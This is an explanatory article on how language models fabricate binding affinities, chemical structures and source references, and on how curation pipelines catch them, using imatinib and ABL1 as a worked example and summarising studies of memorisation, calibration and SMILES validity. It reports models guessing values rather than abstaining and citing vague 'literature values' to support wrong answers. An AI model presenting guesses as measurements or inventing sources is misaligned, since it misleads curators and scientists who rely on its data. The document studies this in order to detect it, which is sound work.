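# Hallucinated scientific data from language models: false binding affinities and chemical structures, and how curation pipelines can catch them

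## Binding data, chemical structures and what counts as a hallucinated record

Most new medicines are small organic molecules that work by binding to a protein. To find one, chemists choose a protein, the target, and measure how strongly candidate compounds bind it. A typical project needs hundreds or thousands of these measurements, according to *BindingDB in 2024* (Liu, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). Public databases collect the results from articles and patents. Each result becomes a record, a row containing the compound, its structure, the target, the measured value and its unit, the conditions of the assay (laboratory test) and the source. Curation means selecting, extracting, checking and standardising published data for such a database.

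Large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, can also write these records. They fill every field in the right format, but any field may be false. The affinity may never have been measured, the structure may belong to another molecule, or the cited article may not exist. People commonly call all of these errors hallucinations, although they arise in different ways and different checks catch them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes false molecular formulas embedded in coherent prose that gives little sign of fabrication. A table gives even less sign, because its rows have no room for hedging that might warn a reader.

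### One record, field by field

Imatinib (brand name Gleevec) treats chronic myeloid leukaemia by blocking an overactive form of ABL1. This protein is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. The public database BindingDB held 8,610 measurements for ABL1 when it generated the listing *Compile Data Set for Download or QSAR*, and the top row of that listing is for imatinib.

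| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | BDBM13530, cid_5291, STI571 | BindingDB's number for imatinib, its PubChem number and an early laboratory code |
| Structure | a drawing on the page, a line of text in the download | the atoms and bonds of the molecule |
| Target | P00519 | ABL1's number in UniProt, a database of proteins |
| Value and unit | Kd 2 nM | binding affinity, in nanomoles per litre |
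| Conditions | pH 7.4, competition binding assay | how the laboratory made the measurement |
| Source | links to the article and its PubMed entry | where the value appeared |
| Date | 5 February 2007 | when the row entered BindingDB |

In this assay, the kinase can bind either to a molecule fixed on a surface or to the free test compound. The more tightly the compound binds, the less kinase stays on the surface. The row also shows a temperature of 2 °C, which is probably a display fault.

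The first fifty rows include eight more for imatinib. They have the same protein number and the same opening words in the assay description, but their Kd values range from 10 nM to 6,000 nM, with one entry of ">10,000 nM". Liu and colleagues point out that one protein number can cover several mutant forms, and *Inhibition of drug-resistant mutants of ABL, KIT, and EGF receptor kinases* (2005) describes mutations that weaken or prevent drug binding. The listing does not show which form each imatinib row refers to. Other ABL1 rows in BindingDB do specify it, for instance as the non-phosphorylated kinase domain or as residues 229 to 512 of the protein. So "imatinib, ABL1, Kd" does not fully describe a measurement, and anyone checking a model's value against this database has to know which row to use.

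The ">" sign means that the laboratory detected no measurable binding up to 10,000 nM. Without the sign, the row would falsely report a measured value of 10,000 nM.

### Kd, Ki and IC50

The dissociation constant, Kd, describes a balance between free and bound molecules. If [P] is the concentration of free protein, [L] that of free compound and [PL] that of the two bound together, then at equilibrium

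Kd = [P][L] / [PL].

The share of protein with a compound attached is [L] / ([L] + Kd), where [L] is the concentration of free compound. At a Kd of 2 nM, a free concentration of 2 nM occupies half the protein and 18 nM occupies 90% of it. A smaller Kd means tighter binding. The inhibition constant, Ki, is also an equilibrium constant, but laboratories derive it from an experiment in which the compound slows an enzyme or displaces another molecule.

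IC50 is the concentration that halves a measured activity. It is a measure of potency and depends on how the laboratory set up the test. Imatinib competes for its binding site with ATP, the molecule from which kinases take their phosphate groups, so more ATP in the tube means that more imatinib is necessary for the same effect. *A Novel Quantitative Kinase Assay Using Bacterial Surface Display and Flow Cytometry* reports a tenfold difference in imatinib's IC50 between 50 and 500 µM ATP. For a simple competitive inhibitor the Cheng–Prusoff equation gives the relation:

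IC50 = Ki (1 + [S]/Km).

Here [S] is the concentration of ATP, the competing substrate, and Km is the ATP concentration at which the enzyme runs at half its top speed. When Km is far below 50 µM, raising the ATP concentration tenfold raises the IC50 nearly tenfold, while Ki stays the same. Converting an IC50 into a Ki therefore requires knowing the ATP concentration used in the assay.

Most of the data that people call binding affinities are IC50s. Liu and colleagues counted 1.8 million IC50s, 560,000 Ki values and 100,000 Kd values among the 2.9 million measurements in BindingDB in 2024. Another 220,000 were EC50s, the concentrations that produce half of a compound's maximum effect.

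Because the constants range over many powers of ten, chemists often use logarithms. The pKd is the negative base-10 logarithm of Kd in moles per litre, and pKi and pIC50 work the same way. A Kd of 10 nM is 10⁻⁸ moles per litre, so its pKd is 8. The 2 nM in the imatinib record gives 8.7, and the 6,000 nM further down gives 5.2. A higher pKd means tighter binding, the reverse of Kd. One log unit is a tenfold difference, so confusing nanomolar with micromolar shifts a value by three units. A bare "8" in an affinity column could be a pKd of 8 or a Kd of 8 nM, which are close, but a bare "5" could be a Kd of 5 nM or a pKd of 5, which is 10,000 nM.

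### Structures, identifiers and provenance

SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. MolBiC's *General Information of the Compound* gives this string for imatinib:

`CN1CCN(Cc2ccc(cc2)C(=O)Nc2ccc(C)c(Nc3nccc(n3)-c3cccnc3)c2)CC1`

Letters stand for atoms (lower-case ones for atoms in aromatic rings), "=" for a double bond and parentheses for a branch. Matching digits mark two atoms that join to close a ring. The reader infers most hydrogens from the ordinary rules of bonding. One molecule has many correct SMILES strings, depending on where the writer starts. The string in PubChem's *Imatinib* (2005) starts from another carbon atom, begins with `CC1=C(C=C(C=C1)`, and writes the aromatic rings with alternating single and double bonds. Comparing the two strings character by character would make the same compound look like two different ones.

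The InChIKey solves most of this problem. Software first converts a structure into an InChI, a standard description of its atoms and connections, and then compresses that into a 27-character code. Both databases give imatinib the InChIKey KTUFNOKKBVMGRW-UHFFFAOYSA-N. The first 14 letters depend on which atoms connect to which, and the later ones depend on details such as how the atoms are arranged in space. The structure can't be worked out from the code, so an InChIKey is useful only for comparison and lookup. It also misses some duplicates. In its release notes for version 37, ChEMBL (2026) reports merging about 400 pairs or groups of tautomers, forms of one compound that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom and a double bond, which the InChI had treated as distinct.

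Database identifiers don't describe a molecule's structure, so one wrong digit can point to an unrelated molecule. Pharos' *imatinib* lists the drug as 5291 in PubChem, CHEMBL941 in ChEMBL and 1423 in DrugCentral. Names can also be ambiguous. PubChem's synonyms for imatinib include "imatinib mesylate", the salt that patients take, whose full structure contains a second component.

Provenance is the information that lets a reader trace a value to the passage, table or database entry it came from. In *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, a January 2026 review by Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, the provenance of a curated experimental finding is always a publication, and a curator may add the sentence that supports the finding. For binding data, recording the exact location saves a checker a long search through the document, because an average article in BindingDB contributes 40 values and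 an average patent 160.

### The databases and the people who fill them

BindingDB now holds 3.2 million measurements for 1.4 million compounds and 11,500 targets. Its own curators extracted 1.6 million of the measurements, mainly from US patents, and most of the rest come from ChEMBL. ChEMBL, which the European Bioinformatics Institute maintains, concentrates on journal articles and has a wider scope, including effects on cells or whole organisms where no single protein target is known, and data on how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound. MacInChem's *ChEMBL 37 is out* (2026) lists 2,921,148 compounds, 24,527,044 activities and 18,552 targets in version 37, from May 2026, drawn from 101,100 documents. About 9.55 million of the activities come from the scientific literature.

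PubChem, at the US National Institutes of Health, is far larger and gets its data from more than 1,000 sources, extracting none from documents itself. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PubChem 2025 update*, report 119 million compounds, 322 million substances and 295 million bioactivities. A "substance" is what a depositor submitted, and a "compound" is a unique structure, so several substances can share one compound.

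BindingDB and ChEMBL import data from each other and both send their data to PubChem, so the three collections overlap heavily. A value that appears in all three may come from one curator's reading of one table, and a pipeline that treats each appearance as independent confirmation could count the same measurement three times.

BindingDB uses both software and manual checking to curate patent data. Each week its software downloads new US patents, selects those with chemical structures and with tables that mention terms such as "IC50" or "Kd", and loads preliminary data into a web form. A trained curator corrects the form against the patent, and a second curator checks it against the patent again before the data go public. Liu and colleagues report an output of about 125,000 values a year. They also acknowledge occasional errors, most often a thousandfold error from confusing nanomolar with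 micromolar.

Wood and colleagues estimate that only 100 to 200 full-time professional curators worldwide maintain the knowledgebases that integrate findings from the biological literature. Europe PMC, a literature archive, holds some 37 million research articles. Wood and colleagues roughly estimate that two to three million publications contain something to curate, with more every year. This workload makes automation attractive. In 2024 the BindingDB team knew of no AI method that would remove the need for human curators, and thought US patents were already so well structured that AI preprocessing would add little. By early 2026 several knowledgebases had automated workflows in development or in use, but Wood and colleagues still want curators to evaluate the output because users depend on error rates close to zero.

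### How a model writes a value

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word fragment, a few digits or a bracket. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The same process produces essays, binding values such as "Kd 2 nM" and SMILES strings.

If the training text repeated a particular value often, that value may well be the most likely continuation. For an obscure compound, some digits will still be more likely than others, and they will tend to resemble the values of similar compounds. Polat and colleagues found that errors in molecular formulas concentrate on these rarely described substances. The row looks the same whether the model recalled the number, estimated it or copied it from a document in its input. If the model also writes "source: measured",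 that field is generated text too and isn't evidence of a measurement.

### Five kinds of false record

A fabricated value is one that a record presents as reported although no source reports it. Suppose no laboratory has tested a new compound against ABL1, but a model enters a Kd of 35 nM at pH 7.4 from a competition binding assay. The row looks plausible because 35 nM is an ordinary value for a kinase inhibitor. The value would still be fabricated even if a later experiment measured 35 nM.

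In an extraction error, the source contains the value, but the record gives it incorrectly or attaches it to the wrong compound, target or unit. For example, BindingDB has an imatinib row with an IC50 of 730 nM, from a test of how many mouse cells survived 72 hours of treatment. A record listing "Kd 730 nM" for imatinib and purified ABL1 would give the correct number for the wrong measurement. Searching the source for "730" would find the number and seem to confirm the record.

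An invalid structure breaks the rules of the notation or of chemical bonding, and is the easiest failure to detect. If the model drops the final "1" from the imatinib string above, the first ring never closes and chemistry software rejects the string.

A valid but wrong structure passes the same software because it describes a possible molecule, though not the one named. Deleting the first letter of the imatinib string removes one methyl group and gives N-desmethylimatinib. According to PubChem, the body makes this compound from the drug, and it has similar potency in the test tube. Its formula differs from imatinib's, so comparing formulas would expose the mistake. Changing `c3cccnc3` to `c3ccncc3` in the original string instead moves one nitrogen by one position. The formula and molecular weight stay the same, so a check has to compare the structures themselves, for example through their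 InChIKeys.

False source references are a separate kind of hallucination because they can accompany a correct value. The article number may match no article, or it may belong to a real paper on kinase inhibitors that never mentions the compound. The second case is harder to catch because it passes a check that only confirms the article exists.

An openly labelled prediction belongs to none of these groups. Chemists routinely estimate properties by computer, and an estimate can be inaccurate without being false as a record. PubChem lists a computed log P of 3.5 for imatinib (log P measures how far a compound prefers an oily solvent to water) and names the program and version, XLogP3 3.0. It lists an experimental value of 3 in a separate section. MolBiC gives 4.59032 for the same property, which is almost certainly also calculated because it has five decimal places. The 35 nM value for the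 untested compound would be equally legitimate in a column for predictions, with the name of the model that made it, but it is a fabrication when entered as a measurement.

### Three ways of obtaining a value

A pipeline can ask the model to answer from memory, using only what it learned in training. Typical failures are fabricated values, wrong structures and false references. The pipeline has no provenance to record because the model opened no source, and any source it gives when asked is also generated text. Asking the model to review its own answer does not solve this problem, because, as Polat and colleagues note, self-critique cannot supply a fact that the model did not learn in training.

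The pipeline can instead supply a document and ask the model to extract the records in it. The output can then be checked against the document, and extraction errors become the main concern. Medicinal chemistry papers often draw a compound in one place, label it "12b", and report its affinity under that label in a table several pages later, so the model has to match the structure to the correct value. The model can also still draw on its memory. If the paper omits the pH or the full structure, the model may fill the gap with something plausible, leaving a row that mixes extracted and fabricated fields. Wood and colleagues note more generally that retrieved text reduces errors but does not ensure correct output.

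If a program copies a value directly from a database into the record, the model cannot invent one, but the program can still choose the wrong entry. For imatinib and ABL1, a query that takes the first Kd gets 2 nM, while one that takes another row from the same page may get 6,000 nM. Polat and colleagues saw a similar problem with crystalline materials, where a live search returned a substance's most stable crystal form instead of the form named in the question. Many compounds have no entry, and errors in the database are copied into the new record. The record should give the database release as well as the entry number, because entries change. For version 37, ChEMBL had curators go through more than 3,000 older structures from BindingDB by hand, so the same query can return different structures in different versions.

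## Asking a model for binding values from memory

Suppose a pipeline sends a model the SMILES string of a kinase inhibitor, names ABL1 as the target and asks for the Kd without supplying a document. The model might reply "Kd 12 nM". It may have recalled this value from its training text or estimated it from the affinities of similar compounds. Recall and estimation aren't clearly separate, because a partly remembered value can also pull an estimate towards the true one.

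A binding value that a model gives from memory may be a reported measurement without its source, or it may be an estimate, which becomes a fabricated value if it is entered as a measurement. Nothing in the reply shows which of the two it is.

### Why models give a number instead of a blank

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The same instruction is the obvious first defence against made-up values in a binding affinity field, so their explanation of why models guess is relevant here.

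Hallucination starts in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but birthdays follow none, so it can only get right the ones it has seen, and it has not seen them all. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing using an idea of Alan Turing's. If a botanist picks 100 plants and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once, the chance that the next plant belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once, indicates how many questions the training text never answered. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

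The full theorem covers questions whose correct answers are random and independent of one another. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the singleton rate, w is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above a certain probability threshold. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its fit to the text by rescaling its probabilities. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gave an earlier lower bound of this kind. The 2025 version adds questions and the answer "I don't know".

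A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The bound allows this because such a model matches its training text badly and so has a large δ. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent later training from producing a model that leaves blanks. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of guessing to the way developers score models. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 2% chance of matching a published affinity exactly. Under this scoring, a guess scores 0.02 points on average and a blank scores zero, so guessing is the better policy however small the chance.

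Their remedy, proposed for benchmarks, is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the 2% guess now has an expected score of about −8.8. They leave open whether existing models would follow such a threshold. A pipeline's own quality figures can also reward guessing. If a team chooses its model by the share of affinity fields it fills, a wrong value counts as much as a correct one.

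### How well this fits affinities

Chemists often make a compound for one project and report its affinity in a single paper, but the number of papers is only a rough guide to the singleton rate. ChEMBL, BindingDB and PubChem copy from one another, so a value from one table may occur several times in the training text. It may also be absent, for instance if the article is behind a paywall. And if a paper prints "12b" beside the affinity but draws 12b on another page, it never gives the structure and the value together in a form that answers the pipeline's question.

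Suppose N is 2.9 million, the number of measurements BindingDB held in 2024, and the answers are pKd values between 4 and 10 with two decimals. Suppose also, purely for the arithmetic, that half of the training examples are singletons. Then 2/w is about 0.003 and the term with N is 0.073, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a wrong value at least 42% of the time.

The assumption of random, independent answers fits binding affinities less well. Similar molecules often bind the same protein with similar strength, so a model can come near a value it has never seen. Under the theorem, though, if the published Kd is 40 nM, then 35 nM and 6,000 nM are equally wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores the size of errors. Counting exact values is the right standard for a data field presented as a measurement, but the bound is of little help to someone deciding which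 compound to test next, because the size of the error matters more for that decision.

By this argument, a model should give many answers in roughly the right range but few exact ones, at least for obscure compounds. The rise in formula errors with compound rarity, mentioned earlier, is consistent with this. For famous compounds, a model may recall a published value exactly, but for the wrong form of the protein. BindingDB's values for imatinib and ABL1, for example, range from 2 nM to 6,000 nM.

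### The digit-retention test

A high correlation between a model's answers and the published values can't show whether the model recalled them, because good estimates would also correlate. Agreement in the later digits is stronger evidence of recall. A model may be able to estimate from chemistry that a compound's pIC50 is around 7, but it probably couldn't distinguish 7.42 from 7.46 that way.

If a model is asked for the pIC50 values of 1,000 compounds, each published to three digits, its answers can be scored by how many leading digits match. For a published value of 7.42, an answer of 7.12 matches one digit, 7.44 matches two and 7.42 matches all three. A model that only estimates might get the first digit right for 400 compounds. It has a one in ten chance of guessing each later digit, so 40 answers would match the first two digits and 4 would match all three. Retention, the share of matching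 answers that also match at the next digit, is 10% at both steps.

Suppose another model recalls 300 of the values and estimates the other 700 with the same skill. The recalled values match at every digit. Together with the estimates that happen to match, they give about 580 matches on one digit, 328 on two and 303 on three. So 57% of the one-digit matches also match on two digits, and 92% of those match on three. On the first digit alone, this model would have looked like a moderately better estimator, matching 58% of the values against 40% for the first model.

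*In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, March 2026) applied the test to nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. The datasets included two that the models had almost certainly memorised, atomic weights and boiling points from Wikipedia, and one that they could not have memorised, antiviral potencies published after their training data ended. The models received no example values. The table pools the results from all nine models.

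| Values | Median correlation | All three digits correct | Retention, digit 1 to 2 | Retention, digit 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights | 1.00 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Boiling points | 0.88 | 42.2% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| Solubility (ESOL) | 0.78 | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.39 | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| Antiviral potency (pIC50) | 0.37 | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Atomisation energy (QM7) | 0.01 | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% |

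The antiviral row is the closest to a binding record. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini reached correlations of about 0.7 on it and had the order of the compounds roughly right. But between them they gave the exact three-digit value only twice in 9,140 answers.

The 10% chance level is only a rule of thumb. In QM7, the second digits of the values cluster, so guesses match them more often. Retention then falls back at the third digit, which is the opposite of what recall would produce. Affinity data could cluster similarly because laboratories tend to report round numbers, and IC50s of 10, 20 and 50 nM become pIC50s of 8.00, 7.70 and 7.30. The later studies by the same group therefore compute the chance level for each dataset from its published values.

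The test also misses approximate recall, in which the model gets only the first digit right. It needs a set of published values for comparison and gives one result for the whole set, so it cannot classify a single reply such as "Kd 12 nM". A pipeline can still run it on a few hundred trusted values for its own targets before relying on a model's memory.

### Seven newer models on two protein targets

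In October 2026, Busch, Tacke and colleagues applied the test to Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*. Two of their four datasets contain potencies against a protein. One covers BACE-1, an enzyme that drug companies have targeted to treat Alzheimer's disease, and the other covers the main protease of SARS-CoV-2. The remaining two cover lipophilicity and solubility (ESOL). They drew 150 test molecules from each dataset, named the dataset in the prompt and asked for the published value to three significant figures, without giving examples. This is close to what a pipeline does when it fills an affinity field from a model's memory, and the prompt even encourages recall.

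None of the seven models retained digits significantly above chance on BACE-1, the protease or lipophilicity, but all except GLM 5.3 Flash did on ESOL. Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37.2% of the ESOL values to three figures, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 19.5%, GPT-6 Astra at 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 12.4%, Haiku 5.5 at 10.6%, GPT-6 Luna at 8.8% and GLM 5.3 Flash at 2.7%.

Publication alone doesn't explain the difference, because the BACE-1 values come from ChEMBL and have been public for years. The researchers searched seven open collections of training text for the molecules. They found 32.4% of the ESOL test molecules as SMILES strings in at least one collection, and none of the 150 BACE-1 molecules. They had limited the three sets other than ESOL to molecules missing from all seven collections, but this rule excluded no BACE-1 or protease candidates. The evidence is indirect because the companies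 keep their own training data secret. It is consistent with a suggestion in the March study that models memorise numbers printed as plain text on many web pages more readily than numbers that circulate in data files, and with the emphasis that Kalai and colleagues put on repetition.

A negative result on 143 scoreable BACE-1 values rules out large-scale recall, but two or three recalled values could still go undetected. The result also applies only to IC50s, since neither protein set contains a Ki or a Kd.

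The models still ranked compounds without significant recall. The rank correlation between their answers and the published values (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) ranged from 0.09 to 0.83 across models and the three unflagged sets. On ESOL it was 0.91 to 0.98 for all seven models, including GLM 5.3 Flash, so even a nearly perfect ranking does not prove recall.

Some replies for ESOL gave the solubility in moles per litre, although the dataset lists its logarithm, so the researchers converted them before scoring. Without the conversion, Sonnet 5.5's rank correlation drops from 0.94 to 0.27. A pipeline that stored the replies unconverted would have recorded correctly recalled values on the wrong scale.

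### Recall depends on the model and the prompt

The March study found no recall of ESOL in any of its nine models, whereas the October study found it in six of seven. Newer training data or different prompts may explain the change, and the comparison cannot separate the two. In March the models had to predict a solubility, while in October they had to give the published value from a named dataset.

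*Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, September 2026) develops the digit test further and applies it more widely, to 22 models and 12 datasets. More than half of the models reproduced published values on five of the datasets, while only isolated combinations of model and dataset did so on the other seven. With the same molecules and prompt, raising the reasoning level from the lowest setting to a higher one led to 89% more flags. A model that passes the test at one setting may therefore fail it at another, so a pipeline should test the setting it will use.

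The March study takes its name from blinding, which means hiding what the question is about to try to prevent recall. At the mildest levels, the prompt names the property. Further levels call it only a "molecular property", and the strictest call it a "sample property" and swap every character in the SMILES strings for another. Each version exists with the original values and with inverted, rescaled ones. Busch and colleagues first tried this on the boiling points, with 30 examples in each prompt. Removing the property's name lowered first-step retention only from 87% to 83%, since the models could evidently work out from the examples what the numbers were. Retention fell to chance only in the version with swapped characters.

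Blinding also helps show how much a prediction depends on prior knowledge of the property. With 1,000 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation fell from about 0.72 to 0.35 on lipophilicity when everything was hidden, but only from 0.96 to 0.92 on solubility. Prior knowledge can also mislead. On QM7, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from about 0.06 with full information to 0.44 with none. A model asked for a value from memory has no examples to correct a mistaken prior.

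### What the models' stated uncertainty is worth

A model would be more useful if it could identify its own weak answers. In the October study, Busch and colleagues also asked each model for a standard deviation with every prediction, this time after showing it between 30 and 1,000 measured examples. They then checked whether larger stated uncertainties went with larger errors. On the three unflagged datasets, the rank correlation was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, with a maximum of 0.46. The uncertainties from conventional prediction programs matched their errors about as well.

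Stated uncertainty correlates only weakly with actual error, but well enough for rough sorting. On the protease set, with 60 or more examples, keeping only the half of the predictions with the smallest stated uncertainty cut the typical (root-mean-square) error by 16 to 32% for the median language model and by 33 to 51% for TabPFN, a general-purpose prediction model for tables. Many confident answers still have large errors, so curators cannot rely on a cut-off in stated uncertainty to decide which values enter a database as facts.

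A small stated uncertainty does not identify a recalled value either. On ESOL, the models stated smaller uncertainties for molecules whose values at least one of them had reproduced, but the difference was too small. With the largest set of examples, Sonnet 5.5's typical error on those molecules was 0.42 times its stated uncertainty, so the stated uncertainty was too large. On molecules whose values no model had reproduced, the typical error was 1.27 times the stated uncertainty, which was therefore too small.

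Another popular check is to repeat the question. The researchers asked each question three times and compared how well the spread of the answers and the stated uncertainty predicted errors. On the unflagged data, the spread was the better predictor in only 8 of 126 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples. On ESOL it was better in 24 of 42, because models tend to repeat a recalled value exactly. Even on ESOL, Sonnet 5.5 gave three identical answers for 18% of the molecules that no model had reproduced, compared with 38% of the others. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore weak evidence that a value is real.

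### How large the errors are: host–guest binding

The zero-shot results above concern digits and rankings. *SUPRABENCH* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) directly measures the size of the error in a neighbouring field, host–guest chemistry. In this field, a ring- or barrel-shaped molecule (the host) holds a smaller molecule or ion (the guest) in its cavity, with no protein involved. The benchmark uses data from SupraBank, a public collection of published measurements, and its tasks include predicting an affinity, picking the guest that binds most strongly out of four and naming the solvent of a measurement.

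The affinity task has 2,609 questions. Each gives the names and SMILES strings of a host and a guest and asks for log Ka in water under standard conditions. Ka is the association constant, the inverse of Kd, so a larger value means tighter binding. For the host α-cyclodextrin and the guest trans-anethole, the benchmark lists a Ka of 710 litres per mole, or a log Ka of 2.85. The corresponding Kd is 1.4 millimolar, which is far weaker binding than that of a typical drug to its target.

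When given no examples, the models had mean absolute errors ranging from 1.25 log units for Gemini 3 Flash to 2.70 for Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-v4 had 1.43, GPT-5.4 Mini 1.55 and Qwen3.5-27B 1.80. These errors range from about 18-fold to 500-fold, which would turn imatinib's 2 nM into 35 nM at the low end or 1,000 nM at the high end.

The comparison includes only language models, so we can't tell from it how much better they are than always guessing the average. The reference values are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. More than 3,000 records had no pH, and the researchers filled in 7.0. They also corrected measurements made at other temperatures, mostly using an average heat of binding for the host instead of a measured one. Some of the apparent error may therefore be in the reference values. The models were better at comparing guests than at giving values. Gemini 3 Flash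 picked the strongest of four guests in 49.8% of cases, about twice the 25% expected by chance, although Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 22.8%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the mean error for all eight models. The increase was tiny for Gemini 3 Flash (1.25 to 1.26) and large for Llama 3.1 8B (2.70 to 4.91). Ma and colleagues describe one case, a barium ion in a cage-like host, where the published log Ka is 2.00. DeepSeek-v4 gave 2.1 when asked directly. When asked to reason first, it cited "typical literature values for similar cryptands" and gave 11.0, which makes the binding constant a billion times too high.

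In another example, Gemini 3 Flash estimated the log Ka of a gadolinium salt at 4.15, close to the published 3.94. Like the earlier reply, this one referred to a typical range in experimental data without naming a source. The same appeal to the literature accompanied a good estimate and an absurd one, so a curator should give it no weight.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to proteins. Drug targets such as ABL1 have a much larger literature than most hosts, which should help, but a protein's binding site is harder to infer from a SMILES string and a name. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 project, GPT4Kinase, as having predicted the binding of kinase inhibitors more accurately than classical docking, without being given examples. Docking fits a computer model of the molecule into the protein. This result concerns estimation and doesn't show whether the model can reproduce a published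 Ki or Kd.

### Thirty measured examples change the picture

Language models can still predict well when given data. In the main part of the October study, Busch and colleagues put measured molecules into the prompt and compared the models with eight conventional baselines trained on the same molecules. With 30 examples, Sonnet 5.5 had a lower error than every baseline on every dataset, and this held across three random selections of the examples.

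Sonnet 5.5 had a modest advantage over TabPFN in predicting potency. Its root-mean-square error was lower by 0.23 log units on BACE-1 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.34) and by 0.10 on the protease (0.03 to 0.18). The difference was 0.50 on lipophilicity, a property about which models have more prior information. Other models did less well. GLM 5.3 Flash was 0.14 log units worse than TabPFN on BACE-1, and only Sonnet 5.5 was clearly better than TabPFN on the protease set. The advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows, and the conventional programs cost far less to run. The test molecules came from the same datasets as the examples, so some probably shared a core structure with them, and a new chemical series would be harder to predict.

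Adding a few examples to the prompt can make predictions worse. In the March study, 60 examples gave a lower correlation than no examples in 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. In SupraBench, adding three solved questions increased the mean affinity error of every model, doubling it to 5.50 for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of examples may partly explain this. SupraBench used the weakest, middle and strongest binders in the pool for every question, regardless of the host, while the 30 examples in the October study were all compounds measured against the protein in question.

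### An empty field or a labelled prediction

For a compound without a document or database entry, a pipeline has two honest options. It can leave the affinity field empty, if the schema allows it, or store the model's number in a separate column for predictions, along with the model's name, the date of the request and any examples in the prompt. The date matters because providers change the models behind a name without notice.

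Whether to fill a missing value with a labelled prediction or leave it empty depends on who will use the dataset. A chemist who has 30 measurements from one assay and wants to rank the next hundred compounds can make good use of labelled predictions. The case for including a prediction is much weaker when the model answers from memory alone, because its stated uncertainty is unreliable and the value may be off by a factor of ten or more. An empty field is the safer default in a dataset that people consult for measurements, because a curator can see that the value is missing and search for it later, but would have no reason to look if a plausible number were already there.

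## Writing chemical structures and testing them

Software can test much of a structure field without looking anything up, whereas no calculation can show that a laboratory measured a Kd of 12 nM. A program can reject a SMILES string that breaks the rules of the notation or gives a carbon atom five bonds, and this takes little computing time. *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models* (Skinnider, 2024) reports that parsing a million strings with RDKit, a widely used open-source chemistry toolkit, took an average of 7.5 minutes on one processor. Valid but wrong structures are harder to catch because finding them requires a trusted reference, and they usually outnumber the invalid ones in model output.

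### Why SMILES is hard for a language model

Aspirin is written `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, where the first `1` opens a ring and the second closes it. The two digits can be far apart in larger molecules. In the imatinib string shown earlier, the first ring opens at the third character and closes at the last. Digits can also be reused within a string. The imatinib string has four `2`s marking two different rings, so whether a given `2` opens or closes a ring depends on everything before it. Brackets must also be paired, and any unmatched digit or bracket leaves a string that represents no molecule, as *Representation of Molecules by Sequences of Instructions* points out. *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models* (2019) reports that a model trained on SMILES had more trouble with molecules that contain many rings, partly for this reason.

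The model also has to keep count of each atom's bonds. A neutral carbon atom forms four, and a double bond counts as two. If a branch opens after an atom, the string returns to that atom only when the branch ends, so the model has to track how many bonds the atom has left until then.

The model does all this with tokens, which don't correspond to atoms. A general-purpose tokeniser groups characters that often occur together in its training text, so one token may hold several ring atoms, or a bracket and a bond symbol. The notation also separates neighbouring atoms, such as the two ring atoms that carry aspirin's side groups, which are at opposite ends of `c1ccccc1`. Nam, Sun and Jung, in *LAUGHS*, describe this as a general weakness of strings derived from molecular graphs, which scatter the atoms of a chemical group along the sequence.

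Models have difficulty even reading SMILES. *Improving Chemical Understanding of LLMs via SMILES Parsing* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2025) reports that models fail at tasks as basic as counting rings. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) tested 16 models on counting the atoms of given elements. From SMILES, GPT-5.4 Mini was right 81.5% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 76.5%. Both scored 100% when given the InChI, which includes the molecular formula near its start. A pipeline should therefore use RDKit for counting, including when checking a model's own answer.

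### Six tests, from parsing to stereochemistry

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least compute. Each string in the table is a slightly corrupted version of the string for aspirin, and the last column gives the first test it fails.

| String | What changed | First test it fails |
|---|---|---|
| `CC(=O)Oc1cccccC(=O)O` | the second ring digit is missing | parsing |
| `CC(=O)(C)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | an extra carbon on the second atom | valence |
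| `CC(=O)Oc1cccc1C(=O)O` | one ring atom is missing | aromaticity |
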